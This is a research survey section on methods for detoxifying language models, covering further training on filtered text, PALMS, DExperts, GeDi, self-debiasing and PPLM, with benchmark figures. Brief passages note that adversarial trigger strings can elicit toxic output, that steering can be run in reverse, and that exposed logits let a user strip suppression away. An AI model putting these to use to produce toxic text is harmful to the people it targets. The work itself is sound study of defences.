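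## Detoxification by further training on non-toxic text

Concept erasure edits the numbers that a network computes. Work on toxic language is mostly concerned with what a model writes, and the most direct way to change that is to go on training the model on harmless text. This procedure, known as domain-adaptive training, has four steps:

1. Score a large collection of documents with a toxicity classifier.
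2. Keep only the least toxic documents.
3. Continue the model's ordinary next-word training on them.
4. Have the model continue a fixed set of prompts, and score what it writes.

Gururangan and colleagues had proposed this kind of extra training in 2020 as a way to adapt models to particular domains and tasks. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) used it against toxicity and built the prompts and measures that many later researchers adopted for the fourth step.

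### What the training rewards

For a text made up of the words $x_1,\dots,x_n$, next-word training minimizes

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_{<t}$ is the text before the word $x_t$. This loss falls when the model gives a higher probability to the word that actually came next. The formula has no term for toxicity, so any detoxifying effect has to come from the choice of documents.

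A toxic word loses probability in this training only because the probabilities must sum to one. In the earlier three-word example, the model continued "My neighbour is a" with "fool" (0.67), "teacher" (0.24) or "nurse" (0.09). Suppose a training document continues with "teacher". The slope of the loss with respect to the logit $u_i$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_i}=p_i-y_i$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for the word in the document and 0 for the others. Training moves each logit against its slope. If it moved the logits directly, with a step size of 1, "teacher" would gain 0.76, "fool" would lose 0.67 and "nurse" would lose 0.09. The new probabilities would be 0.55 for "teacher", 0.36 for "fool" and 0.09 for "nurse". "Fool" drops the most because it was the likeliest of the wrong words, and the fact that it is an insult plays no part. If the model had favored "nurse", then "nurse" would have dropped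 the most.

Real training changes the weights rather than the logits directly, so each step also affects other contexts. But it acts directly only on contexts that occur in the chosen documents, and the least toxic documents on the web contain few hostile sentences. The way the model has learned to continue a hostile sentence therefore changes only to the extent that it depends on the same weights as harmless text. The slopes also shrink towards zero as the harmless continuation becomes likely, so further training changes little, even if the associations that once produced "fool" are still in the weights.

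### A hundred thousand half-sentences

Gehman and colleagues took their prompts from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Toxic sentences are rare there, so they drew 25,000 sentences from each of four equal ranges of toxicity score, for 100,000 in all. They cut each sentence in half and used the first half as the prompt. About 22,000 of the prompts are toxic, meaning they score at least 0.5 on their own, and about 77,000 are not.

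The scores come from Perspective API, a commercial classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia and news sites. It estimates the probability that readers would find a text toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to make people leave a discussion. When three of the researchers judged samples, they agreed with the classifier on 88% of web documents but only 80% of texts written by GPT-2.

A model writes 25 continuations of each prompt, each up to 20 tokens long, and two measures summarize the scores:

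- **Expected maximum toxicity** is the highest score among the 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts.
- **Toxicity probability** is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more.

Both measures describe the worst of 25 attempts, so they are much higher than the rate at which a user would see toxic text. GPT-2's toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts was 0.48. If all of those prompts were equally risky, a rate of 2.6% per continuation would be enough to produce it:

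$$1-(1-0.026)^{25}\approx 0.48$$

The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 0.50 on the same prompts, hardly different from the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters.

### GPT-2 after 150,000 harmless documents

Gehman and colleagues further trained the smallest GPT-2 on the least toxic 2% of OpenWebText documents, making three passes through them. These 151,915 documents all had toxicity scores of 0.032 or lower, and none overlapped with the prompts. For comparison, they trained another copy of GPT-2 on the same number of highly toxic documents, whose average toxicity score was 0.59.

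They also tried control tokens, which are markers placed in front of a text to indicate what kind of text follows. They marked a random sample of documents as toxic or non-toxic, continued training GPT-2 on the marked documents, and then put the non-toxic marker in front of every prompt.

| GPT-2 version | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
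|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| Trained on non-toxic text | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| Trained with control tokens | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| Trained on toxic text | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.77 |

Training on non-toxic text halved the toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts and lowered it by a third on toxic ones. Only one other method in the study, which steers the model during generation, did better. The model lost little fluency. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, rose only from 18.0 to 18.6 on ordinary web pages.

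The detoxified model still wrote at least one toxic continuation for 59% of the toxic prompts and for almost a quarter of the harmless ones. The improvement was smaller on toxic prompts, as one would expect if the training mostly affects the contexts that appear in the training text.

The control tokens had little effect. One likely reason is that toxic documents are rare. Only about 2% of OpenWebText documents score 0.5 or more for toxicity, so if that was the cut-off, nearly all the documents in the sample carried the non-toxic marker, and the marker gave the model little information. Control tokens are also designed only to suppress toxic text. The model still learns from toxic documents, and a user can request such text by inserting the toxic marker.

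Further training on toxic text, using the same procedure, made GPT-2 more toxic. This training started from the original GPT-2 rather than the detoxified copy, so it did not test whether toxicity could be restored after detoxification.

For 327 of the 100,000 prompts, all the models in the study, including the detoxified ones, produced at least one continuation that scored 0.9 for toxicity. Many of these prompts were toxic themselves. Others looked harmless but ended in an opening quotation mark or in the first words of a stock phrase, such as "full of".

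### Whether a model can forget

Because some toxicity remained, Gehman and colleagues considered it an open question whether language models can "ever fully 'forget' toxic pretraining data through further adaptation". They suggested that toxicity may remain because the model has memorized toxic passages, as language models are known to do with other text, or because toxic examples stand out more during training, which would make them harder to unlearn.

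Toxic output that remains after further training could plausibly come from memorized passages or from a more general ability to continue a hostile sentence in the same tone. RealToxicityPrompts estimates that 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's original training data were toxic, or roughly 340,000 out of 8 million. The further training added about 150,000 non-toxic documents and removed nothing. The experiments measured only what the models wrote, so they do not distinguish between the two explanations.

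Even a model never trained on toxic text would produce some toxicity, but how much is hard to estimate from the 2020 experiments. Gehman and colleagues described one of the systems they tested, which scored 0.82 on toxic prompts, as trained only on Wikipedia. By their own account of its training, however, it was the general-purpose model CTRL with a control token for Wikipedia, and it had also been trained on web text.

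*IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) trained a billion-parameter model from scratch on web text, after replacing every training example that a classifier scored above 0.25 for toxicity. The model still wrote something toxic for 51% of the toxic prompts, compared with 85% for a model of the same design trained on unfiltered text. The model and classifier differ from those behind the GPT-2 figure, and the filtered text was not perfectly clean, but the results suggest that much of the 59% left in GPT-2 might also have been there after retraining on filtered data. A toxic reply to a toxic prompt is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that a model remembers toxic documents.

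### Eighty written answers

In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021), at OpenAI, further trained a model on a small, hand-written dataset instead of a large filtered one. They chose eight sensitive subjects, such as violence, health and injustice, and wrote down the position a model should take on each. They then wrote 80 questions and hired a professional writer to answer each in 40 to 340 words. Seventy questions covered general topics, such as why San Francisco does not build more housing. The other ten covered subjects on which the model had done badly. For example, the writer answered a question about what makes a person beautiful by explaining that standards differ between people and cultures.

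They fine-tuned GPT-3 models of eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on these answers, with two passes through the data. They also fine-tuned a control group of models on 100 passages of similar length from books and Wikipedia, to check whether good writing alone would have the same effect.

Each model gave three answers to each of 40 new questions on the sensitive subjects. Solaiman and Dennison found that the models trained on the written answers were less toxic on average. The largest model was the most toxic before fine-tuning and the least toxic afterward. The control models' toxicity fell between that of the original models and that of the models trained on the written answers, so some of the improvement came from training on well-written text of any kind. Human raters who did not know which model had written an answer also judged the fine-tuned models closer to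 the intended positions. On most standard tests of ability, the largest model stayed within one percentage point of its original accuracy.

Eighty answers contain at most about 27,000 words, which is very little text for changing a model of this size. Solaiman and Dennison also noted that 34 of the 40 test questions had no similar question in the training set. They speculated that the model was drawing on text in its original training data that expressed the desired attitudes. If so, fine-tuning mainly changed which existing behaviors the model showed, and there is no reason to think that it deleted the others. They added that the same method could in theory bring out nearly any position, which would include toxic ones.

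When the PALMS models completed phrases about social groups, some of the smaller fine-tuned models still associated Muslims with terrorism. Solaiman and Dennison did not try to bring the old behavior back with further training. They cited the work of Bolukbasi and colleagues as foundational among earlier debiasing methods, but PALMS uses neither the gender direction nor the projection from that work.

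### Training a model on its own harmless text

The documents can also come from the model itself. In *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models* (2022), Wang, Ping and colleagues had a model write 100,000 documents, kept the less toxic half, and trained the model on those with the ordinary next-word loss. In the version that worked best overall, they had the model continue the first half of each of the least toxic documents it had written without a prompt. This produced varied and mostly harmless text.

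They compared several training sets on a model with 1.3 billion parameters, using the full set of 100,000 prompts:

| Training text | Toxicity probability, all prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 59% | 90% | 10.2 |
| Comments that people had labeled non-toxic | 61% | 90% | 11.5 |
| Filtered web text, about 150,000 documents | 43% | 79% | 10.4 |
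| The model's own filtered text, about 50,000 documents | 37% | 77% | 11.2 |

The model's own filtered text worked better than web text, with a third as many documents. Wang and colleagues reasoned that this text covers what the model is most likely to write, and that training on it resembles generation, when the model continues its own words. Comments that people had labeled non-toxic did not help. Wang and colleagues suspected that these comments were still more toxic on average than the model's filtered text, so a "non-toxic" label is not enough if the cut-off is lenient.

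Training a model on its own filtered output gives it no new facts and no examples of better behavior than it could already produce. It only makes some of the model's existing outputs more likely. This fits Solaiman and Dennison's guess that fine-tuning selects among things the model has already learned.

Wang and colleagues then repeated the experiment with models of up to 530 billion parameters, all trained on the same original data. Before detoxification, size made almost no difference to toxicity, from which they inferred that toxicity comes from the data. After detoxification, larger models had improved less:

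| Parameters | Original | After filtered web text | After the model's own text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 126 million | 57% | 37% | 30% |
| 357 million | 58% | 43% | 36% |
| 1.3 billion | 59% | 43% | 37% |
| 8.3 billion | 59% | 45% | 38% |
| 530 billion | 59% | 49% | 43% |

Training the largest model for five passes through its own generated text, instead of three, lowered toxicity to 39%. But average accuracy on nine language tasks fell to 58.8%, from 64.6% originally and 62.6% after three passes. Doubling the amount of text lowered toxicity to 41% with a smaller loss of accuracy. Human raters who read samples from 19 models agreed closely with the classifier's ranking and also found larger models harder to detoxify.

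This seems to contradict PALMS, where the largest models improved most, but the two studies measured different things. Solaiman and Dennison tested answers to questions in the same format as their training data. A larger model may learn a style of answering more quickly from a few examples and still be just as likely to continue a hostile half-sentence with more hostile text. Their largest model was also the most toxic to begin with, so it had more room to improve.

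Wang and colleagues described the problem as getting large models to "unlearn the toxic content seen at pre-training", but one of their own experiments shows why the toxicity scores cannot establish that a model has done so. They inserted adapters, which are small extra layers, into a finished model and trained only those, leaving all the original weights unchanged. With adapters trained on text it had generated, the 530-billion-parameter model reached a toxicity probability of 41%, slightly better than the 43% from training every weight, and its perplexity was also lower.

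Removing the adapters restores the original model with all of its toxicity, so the method is suppression as this report uses the term. This recovery test requires no training. The result does not show that training every weight also leaves the toxic associations in place. But a measure that gives practically the same result in both cases cannot be used to determine whether anything has been removed from the weights.

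### Fine-tuning methods in 2025 and 2026

Recent methods still fine-tune finished models, but they usually change either the training text or the loss. *UniDetox* (2025), for instance, aims to produce text that will detoxify many different models. It reports that text produced with GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, also lowered toxicity in three newer models with about 7 billion parameters each, without adjustment for each model. Text sampled from GPT-2 XL in the ordinary way had some detoxifying effect on other models too, so part of the benefit of fine-tuning may have little to do with how carefully the text was chosen, as with the control group in PALMS.

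Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, rewrote toxic text instead of discarding it. They started from a collection of hate speech and instructed a language model to rewrite each passage without the toxicity. During the rewriting, they lowered the logits of words that a second model, trained on the hate speech, preferred. From several rewrites they chose the one with the best combination of low toxicity and similar meaning, and then fine-tuned other models on the result. The following figures are toxicity probabilities on prompts about social groups, along with a measure of variety, the number of distinct three-word sequences in the 25 continuations relative to their length:

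| Model | Toxicity, original | After UniDetox | After rewritten text | Variety, original | Variety after rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.79 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

These reductions are much larger than those of 2020 and 2022, but the prompts and classifier are different, so the figures are not directly comparable. Hostility towards people with disabilities, a type of toxicity missing from the rewritten text, also fell, from 0.40 to 0.19 for GPT-2 XL. Accuracy on a broad multiple-choice exam fell by one to four percentage points.

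The loss of variety makes the toxicity figures harder to interpret, because a model that repeats itself has fewer chances to write something toxic in 25 attempts. If each continuation has a 3% chance of being toxic, then 25 independent continuations include a toxic one 53% of the time. If the 25 include only ten different continuations, this falls to 26%, even though the model writes toxic text as often as before. This effect may explain some of the improvement in the table. Perplexity also rose, from 7.5 to 18.4 for LLaMA2-7B.

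Shao and colleagues argue that training-based methods cannot completely suppress a model's inherent toxicity, but that cleaning the original training data could. Their experiments do not test the claim about cleaning, because the models they fine-tuned had already learned from uncleaned data.

Coalson and colleagues changed the loss so that it does penalize toxic text. They estimated how much each token in the training data raised the probability of toxic output, and marked up to 2% of the tokens as harmful. For a document with the set $T$ of marked tokens, training then minimizes

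$$-\sum_{t\notin T}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})+\lambda\sum_{t\in T}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

The first sum is the ordinary loss. The second has the opposite sign, so the loss falls when a marked token becomes less likely, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. Unlike ordinary domain-adaptive training, the penalty acts directly on the contexts in which toxic words occur. Fine-tuning with this loss reduced toxicity probability by a factor of 3.9 to 8.3, depending on the model, and reduced fluency very little.

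They also ran a kind of recovery test on models with 410 million parameters. For each of 100 prompts, a program searched for a string of characters that would make a toxic continuation more likely when added to the prompt. With these strings, roughly 40% of the outputs were toxic, both for the original model and for one fine-tuned on human preferences between pairs of answers. Preference training had lowered toxicity in ordinary use but gave almost no protection against a deliberate search. For a model trained with the penalty from the start, 22% of the outputs were toxic. Determining how much of this 22% reflects stored toxicity would require running the same attack on a model that had never seen toxic text.

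The penalty can also apply to representations. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) adds to the ordinary loss a term that grows when a probe detects toxicity in one of the model's layers. The probe stays fixed while the model changes, so it should be even easier to evade than Elazar and Goldberg's adversary, which kept learning. A low reading from the probe is therefore no evidence of removal.

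*Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) concludes from studies of models' internal workings that further training on non-toxic text may reduce toxic behavior without fully removing the capability behind it. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) describes fine-tuning models on pairs of toxic and rewritten sentences, which made their output much less toxic without lowering their exam scores. One of them, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, also became better at recognizing implicit hate speech, though it should have become worse if it had lost its knowledge of toxic language.

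## Detoxification during text generation

Controlled decoding changes the probabilities used to pick each next word without changing the model's weights. The simplest methods adjust those probabilities word by word. Others use additional models or run the same model twice, and one changes the model's internal representations.

### Penalties for single words

A word filter blocks every word on a list, as the earlier example blocked "fool". Gehman and colleagues applied a word filter to GPT-2 using a public list of profanity and slurs, and gave zero probability to any token that would complete a listed word.

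They also tried vocabulary shifting, which makes words less likely without banning them. It adds a term to each word's logit $u_i$:

$$u_i' = u_i+\beta\, w_i\cdot t$$

Here $w_i$ holds two numbers for how strongly the word is associated with toxic and non-toxic documents, $t$ selects the non-toxic number, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the adjustment. Training on toxic and non-toxic web pages set the numbers in $w_i$ and left GPT-2's weights unchanged.

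| | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| Word filter | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Vocabulary shifting | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.39 |

Neither method helped much, probably because toxicity often depends on how words combine. Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, give examples of biased text from GPT-2 XL that contains no objectionable word. They also note that a widely used list of 403 banned terms includes "tied up" and "make me some", phrases a model needs for many innocent sentences. Vocabulary shifting has a similar weakness because it adjusts a word the same way in every context.

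### A smaller model that classifies each candidate

In *GeDi*, Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) used a second language model to take the context into account. They fine-tuned this model, a GPT-2 with 345 million parameters, on comments that people had labeled toxic or non-toxic, each preceded by a marker for its label. Gehman and colleagues had used such markers to make a model write non-toxic text directly. GeDi uses the fine-tuned model only to help evaluate the candidate words of a larger model, the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL.

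At each step the small model reads the text so far twice, once after each marker, and gives every possible next word two probabilities. Bayes' rule turns these into the probability that the text $x_{1:t}$, including the candidate word, is non-toxic. If both classes are equally common, this is

$$P(\text{non-toxic}\mid x_{1:t})=\frac{P(x_{1:t}\mid\text{non-toxic})}{P(x_{1:t}\mid\text{non-toxic})+P(x_{1:t}\mid\text{toxic})}$$

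GeDi adjusts for the length of the text when it estimates the probability that the text would be non-toxic with a candidate word added. It then raises this probability to a power $\omega$ greater than 1, multiplies the large model's probability for the word by the result, and rescales so that the probabilities of all candidate words sum to one.

Suppose the small model gives "fool" a probability of 0.02 after the non-toxic marker and 0.18 after the toxic one. If we ignore the earlier words, the probability that the text is non-toxic with "fool" added is 0.02/0.20, or 0.1. If "teacher" gets 0.06 and 0.04, the corresponding probability is 0.6. With $\omega=2$, the program multiplies the large model's probability for "fool" by $0.1^2$, or 0.01, and for "teacher" by $0.6^2$, or 0.36.

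An ordinary classifier would have to process the text once for each of the tens of thousands of candidate words in the vocabulary. GeDi scores them all in two passes. The comparison also cancels whatever the two classes have in common. A model trained on internet comments gives higher probability to words typical of comments, but it does so after both markers, so this hardly affects the ratio.

Human raters scored 100 samples for toxicity on a scale from 1 to 3. The average was 1.45 for GPT-2 XL and 1.17 with GeDi. Linguistic quality, on a scale from 1 to 4, rose from 3.23 to 3.44 with GeDi.

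### Adding an expert and subtracting an anti-expert

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DEXPERTS*, dropped the classification step and combined the models' logits directly. They fine-tuned one GPT-2 model, the expert, on about 1.4 million comments that no annotator had marked as toxic. They fine-tuned another, the anti-expert, on about 160,000 comments that at least half of the annotators had marked as toxic. Both read the same text as the unchanged base model, and the program computes

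$$\tilde P=\operatorname{softmax}\left(z+\alpha\,(z^{+}-z^{-})\right)$$

where $z$, $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the logits of the base model, the expert and the anti-expert, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Written with probabilities, the same rule is

$$\tilde P\propto P\left(\frac{P^{+}}{P^{-}}\right)^{\alpha}$$

so a word gains if the expert gives it a higher probability than the anti-expert does, and loses in the opposite case. Researchers later reused this kind of subtraction for unlearning.

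Take a text that begins "My neighbour is", with three candidates for the next word and $\alpha=2$, the value in the detoxification experiments:

| | kind | odd | insulting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base logit $z$ | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Expert logit $z^+$ | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Anti-expert logit $z^-$ | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Difference $z^+-z^-$ | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Combined logit | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| Probability before | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
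| Probability after | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.006 |

"Insulting" was the most likely word, but its probability falls almost to zero. "Odd" also becomes less likely, although its logit stays the same, because "kind" now has most of the total probability.

The example also shows why an expert is useful. Liu and colleagues tried a version that uses the base model in place of the expert. The combined logits are then $3z-2z^-$, or 2, 1 and 1, and "insulting" keeps a probability of 0.21. The base model already favors the insult, so it differs less from the anti-expert than a model trained on non-toxic comments does.

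Before combining the base model's predictions with the experts', DExperts keeps only the base model's most probable words, which together account for 90% of the probability. This prevents the experts from introducing words that make no sense in context. But if every likely continuation is hostile, DExperts can only choose a hostile one.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), generating 25 continuations for each of 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. In the table, perplexity is calculated on the generated text using GPT-2 XL, and variety is again based on the number of distinct three-word sequences.

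| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.527 | 0.520 | 25.5 | 0.85 |
| Further training on non-toxic web text | 0.428 | 0.360 | 31.2 | 0.84 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.217 | 60.0 | 0.83 |
| Expert alone | 0.485 | 0.464 | 40.6 | 0.86 |
| Anti-expert without expert | 0.352 | 0.191 | 52.0 | 0.73 |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.4 | 0.84 |

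DExperts reduced the toxicity probability by three quarters. Its text was about as fluent as the further-trained model's and almost as varied as the original model's. Because variety hardly changed, repetition cannot explain much of the drop in toxicity, although it might for the rewritten-text method of Shao and colleagues.

The expert on its own was nearly as toxic as GPT-2 Large. Wang and colleagues later got a similar result when they trained on comments that people had labeled non-toxic. Most of the effect of DExperts therefore comes from the contrast between the two comment models, and neither has to be a good detoxified model on its own.

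Krause and colleagues' raters gave GeDi good marks for text generated by always choosing the most likely word. Liu and colleagues, who found that GeDi had high perplexity, drew words at random according to their probabilities, which may explain the apparent conflict between the two results.

Human raters also compared pairs of continuations from DExperts and GPT-2 Large. They found the two equally fluent, and judged DExperts less toxic only 10% more often than they judged GPT-2 Large less toxic. A small difference is to be expected because most random pairs contain no toxic text. If all prompts were equally risky, GPT-2 Large's 0.520 probability of producing at least one toxic text in 25 continuations would mean that 2.9% of its single continuations were toxic, and DExperts' probability of 0.128 would mean 0.5%.

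The comment models can be much smaller than the model they steer, and they need little data. DExperts reduced toxicity to roughly GeDi's level with about 650 comments for each comment model and around three minutes of training. Liu and colleagues also steered Ada, a version of GPT-3 that they could reach only through OpenAI's interface. The interface returned probabilities for only the 100 most likely words at each step, but the toxicity probability still fell from 0.515 to 0.111.

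All of these figures are for non-toxic prompts, so they are weak evidence of how DExperts would perform on the toxic prompts, where GPT-2 still had a toxicity probability of 0.59 after further training.

### Using what the model knows about toxicity

Schick and colleagues replaced the outside models with a second run of the same model. They put a sentence in front of the prompt that invites the behavior they want to avoid, such as "The following text contains a threat". Words that become more likely after this invitation are suspect. For a word $w$ and a prompt $x$, the program computes

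$$\Delta(w)=p(w\mid x)-p(w\mid \text{invitation},x)$$

If $\Delta$ is zero or positive, the word's probability stays the same until rescaling. If $\Delta$ is negative, the program multiplies the probability by $e^{\lambda\Delta}$ or 0.01, whichever is larger.

In the earlier three-word example, the model gave "fool" a probability of 0.67, "teacher" 0.24 and "nurse" 0.09. Suppose the invitation raises "fool" to 0.80 and lowers the other two. Then $\Delta$ is −0.13 for "fool", and with $\lambda=10$ the factor is 0.27. After rescaling, "fool" has a probability of 0.36. With $\lambda=100$, the factor reaches its floor of 0.01, and the probability of "fool" falls to 0.02.

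The method has little effect when the toxic word is nearly certain even without the invitation. If the invitation raises the probability of "fool" from 0.98 to 0.99, the factor at $\lambda=10$ is 0.90. This may explain why, in one of Schick and colleagues' examples, GPT-2 XL produced the same death threat with and without self-debiasing. The prompt in that example broke off in the middle of an abusive quotation.

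They tested self-debiasing on 1,225 especially difficult prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, generating one continuation for each. Gehman and colleagues had selected these prompts because every model they tested, before any detoxification, produced at least one continuation with a toxicity score of 0.9 or higher.

| Method | Toxic continuations | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 61.1% | 17.5 |
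| Self-debiasing, $\lambda=10$ | 45.7% | 17.6 |
| Self-debiasing, $\lambda=50$ | 34.7% | 19.2 |
| Self-debiasing, $\lambda=100$ | 29.5% | 21.4 |
| Filter with 403 banned terms | 44.5% | not reported |
| The same filter and self-debiasing, $\lambda=10$ | 36.5% | not reported |
| Further training on 10,000 non-toxic documents | 51.5% | 18.8 |

On these prompts, a simple filter did about as well as mild self-debiasing, and combining the two worked better than either. Human raters read continuations of 100 of the prompts and judged 39.0% toxic for GPT-2 XL and 19.7% toxic after self-debiasing with $\lambda=100$. The Perspective API classifier flagged 69% and 31% of the same texts, far more than the raters did, but the relative reduction was similar.

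Self-debiasing works only if the model has learned what toxic language is. Schick and colleagues checked this by showing models a text and asking whether it contained, for example, a threat. Across six such attributes, GPT-2 XL agreed with Perspective API 72.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and the largest model, an 11-billion-parameter T5, agreed 87.3% of the time. The smallest GPT-2 did no better than chance. In a separate test on stereotypes, RoBERTa improved most. Schick and colleagues suggested this was because it had seen more biased text, having trained on web text as well as on Wikipedia and books. Self-debiasing would not work on a model with all knowledge of toxic language removed.

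### Changing the representations at each step

The deepest intervention is the Plug and Play Language Model, or PPLM. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, attached a small classifier to GPT-2 and used it to change the model's representations while it was writing. A transformer stores some of the numbers it has computed for the earlier words, and it consults them when it predicts the next one. PPLM adds a correction $\Delta H$ to this stored history $H$:

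$$\Delta H\leftarrow\Delta H+\alpha\,\frac{\nabla\log p(a\mid H+\Delta H)}{\|\nabla\log p(a\mid H+\Delta H)\|^{\gamma}}$$

Here $a$ is the desired attribute, $\alpha$ the step size and $\gamma$ a scaling constant. The gradient $\nabla$ gives the direction in which the classifier's estimate for $a$ rises fastest. For detoxification, the classifier detects toxicity, and the correction goes against its gradient. The program takes 3 to 10 such steps, recomputes the probabilities of the next word, picks a word, and repeats the process for the following word.

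Corrections based only on the classifier would soon make the text incoherent. PPLM therefore also penalizes corrections that move the next-word probabilities far from the original ones, and it picks each word from a weighted geometric mean of the original and changed probabilities.

When Dathathri and colleagues used their method, PPLM, to change GPT-2's history of activations to favor a list of topic keywords, the model also wrote more related words that were not on the list. Raters judged 47.8% of PPLM's passages to be on topic, compared with 35.7% for a method that only made the listed words more likely. Part of that gap comes from PPLM choosing the best of several samples, but in a separate comparison this selection added less than five percentage points.

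Dathathri and colleagues tested whether PPLM reduced toxicity on prompts that consisted of the name of a social group. The share of toxic samples fell from 10% to 6% for "Asians" and from 12% to 4% for "Jews", but rose from 8% to 10% for "Blacks". They also tested trigger strings found by a program that searches for text likely to make GPT-2 write racist output. With these triggers, toxicity fell from 63.6% to 4.6%. However, the program had searched for triggers against GPT-2 without PPLM, so the result does not show how well PPLM would work against triggers designed to defeat it.

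In Gehman and colleagues' comparison, PPLM had the lowest expected maximum toxicity of any method, 0.52 on toxic prompts and 0.32 on non-toxic ones. The toxicity probabilities were 0.49 and 0.17. But each continuation took 14 seconds, compared with 0.2 for ordinary GPT-2. To save time, they generated only 10 continuations per prompt with PPLM and 25 with every other method, which makes PPLM look better, because the worst of 10 attempts is usually less bad than the worst of 25. A toxicity probability of 0.17 over 10 attempts could mean anything up to

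$$1-(1-0.17)^{25/10}\approx 0.37$$

over 25. Further training on non-toxic text had scored 0.23 over 25 attempts, so the comparison does not establish which method was better. PPLM also ran on a larger GPT-2 and chose only among the ten likeliest words at each step, which may have reduced toxicity by itself.

A later test by Liu and colleagues supports this doubt about PPLM. They used PPLM on GPT-2 Large to generate 25 continuations for each of 1,000 non-toxic prompts. Expected maximum toxicity was 0.520, almost the same as the 0.527 without PPLM. They had retrained the classifier for the larger model and tried several settings, but they tried the settings on only twenty prompts because each continuation took 25 seconds, compared with a third of a second for DExperts. Better settings might have helped PPLM, but its reputation as the most effective method in 2020 is based on an unequal comparison.

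### Why the original behavior always returns

All of these methods work by suppression, so switching them off restores the original behavior exactly, just as removing Wang and colleagues' adapters does. Dathathri and colleagues presented this as an advantage of PPLM, since setting its strength to zero "fully recovers the original model".

Most of the procedures can also run in reverse. In the DExperts example, $\alpha=-2$ gives "insulting" a probability of 0.99. Liu and colleagues also steered sentiment in both directions, using experts trained on positive and negative film reviews. From neutral prompts, GPT-2 Large wrote positive continuations 50% of the time. With $\alpha=3.2$ the share was 94%, and with $\alpha=-3.2$ it was 4%. Liu's and Dathathri's groups both acknowledged that people could use their methods to produce toxic text.

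Suppression can still be enough when users reach the model only through a service that someone else controls, because they see only the finished text and cannot set $\alpha$ to zero. These users are affected by how often toxic text gets through. On non-toxic prompts, DExperts let it through less often than further training, which does change the weights. An operator may also prefer to keep the knowledge in place, so that the same model can recognize abuse for a moderator and avoid writing it for everyone else, with suppression set to a different strength for each use.

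The service has to limit what else it reveals. Suppose it returned the combined logits from the DExperts example, 3, 1 and −2, and the two comment models were public. A user could compute $\alpha(z^+-z^-)$, which is 2, 0 and −4, and subtract it from the combined logits to get the base model's logits, 1, 1 and 2. The user would lack only the logits for words that the program had discarded beforehand.

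Steering also works only while the person running it chooses to use it. When Liu and colleagues steered GPT-3, OpenAI supplied the original probabilities and the researchers adjusted them on their side. A customer with that arrangement can stop steering at any time. So can anyone who downloads a model's weights, even if the developer supplies a filter or an anti-expert with them.

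## What detoxification damaged and what toxicity scores missed

Gehman and colleagues used Perspective API both to choose harmless web pages for training GPT-2 and to score what GPT-2 then wrote. Such arrangements were common. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) counted 29 papers that filtered training data with Perspective and 61 that evaluated language models with it. Researchers who used a different classifier often trained it on comments released by Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that runs Perspective. If these classifiers share a mistake, it can affect the training text, the model's output and the final score, and none of the three will reveal it.

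### How one error passes through every stage

Toxicity classifiers tend to give overly high scores to harmless text that names a minority or is written in African American English (AAE), a dialect spoken by many Black Americans. In Jigsaw's own early tests, "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five sets of labeled tweets, and the classifiers from all five predicted abuse more often in AAE than in standard American English. Sap and colleagues also found in 2019 that such models were up to twice as likely to label AAE tweets offensive, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026).

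*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons why toxicity datasets link African American English (AAE) and mentions of minorities to toxicity. People who label comments are often unfamiliar with AAE and mistake it for rudeness. Many toxic comments also attack minorities, so the words for those minorities become correlated with toxicity.

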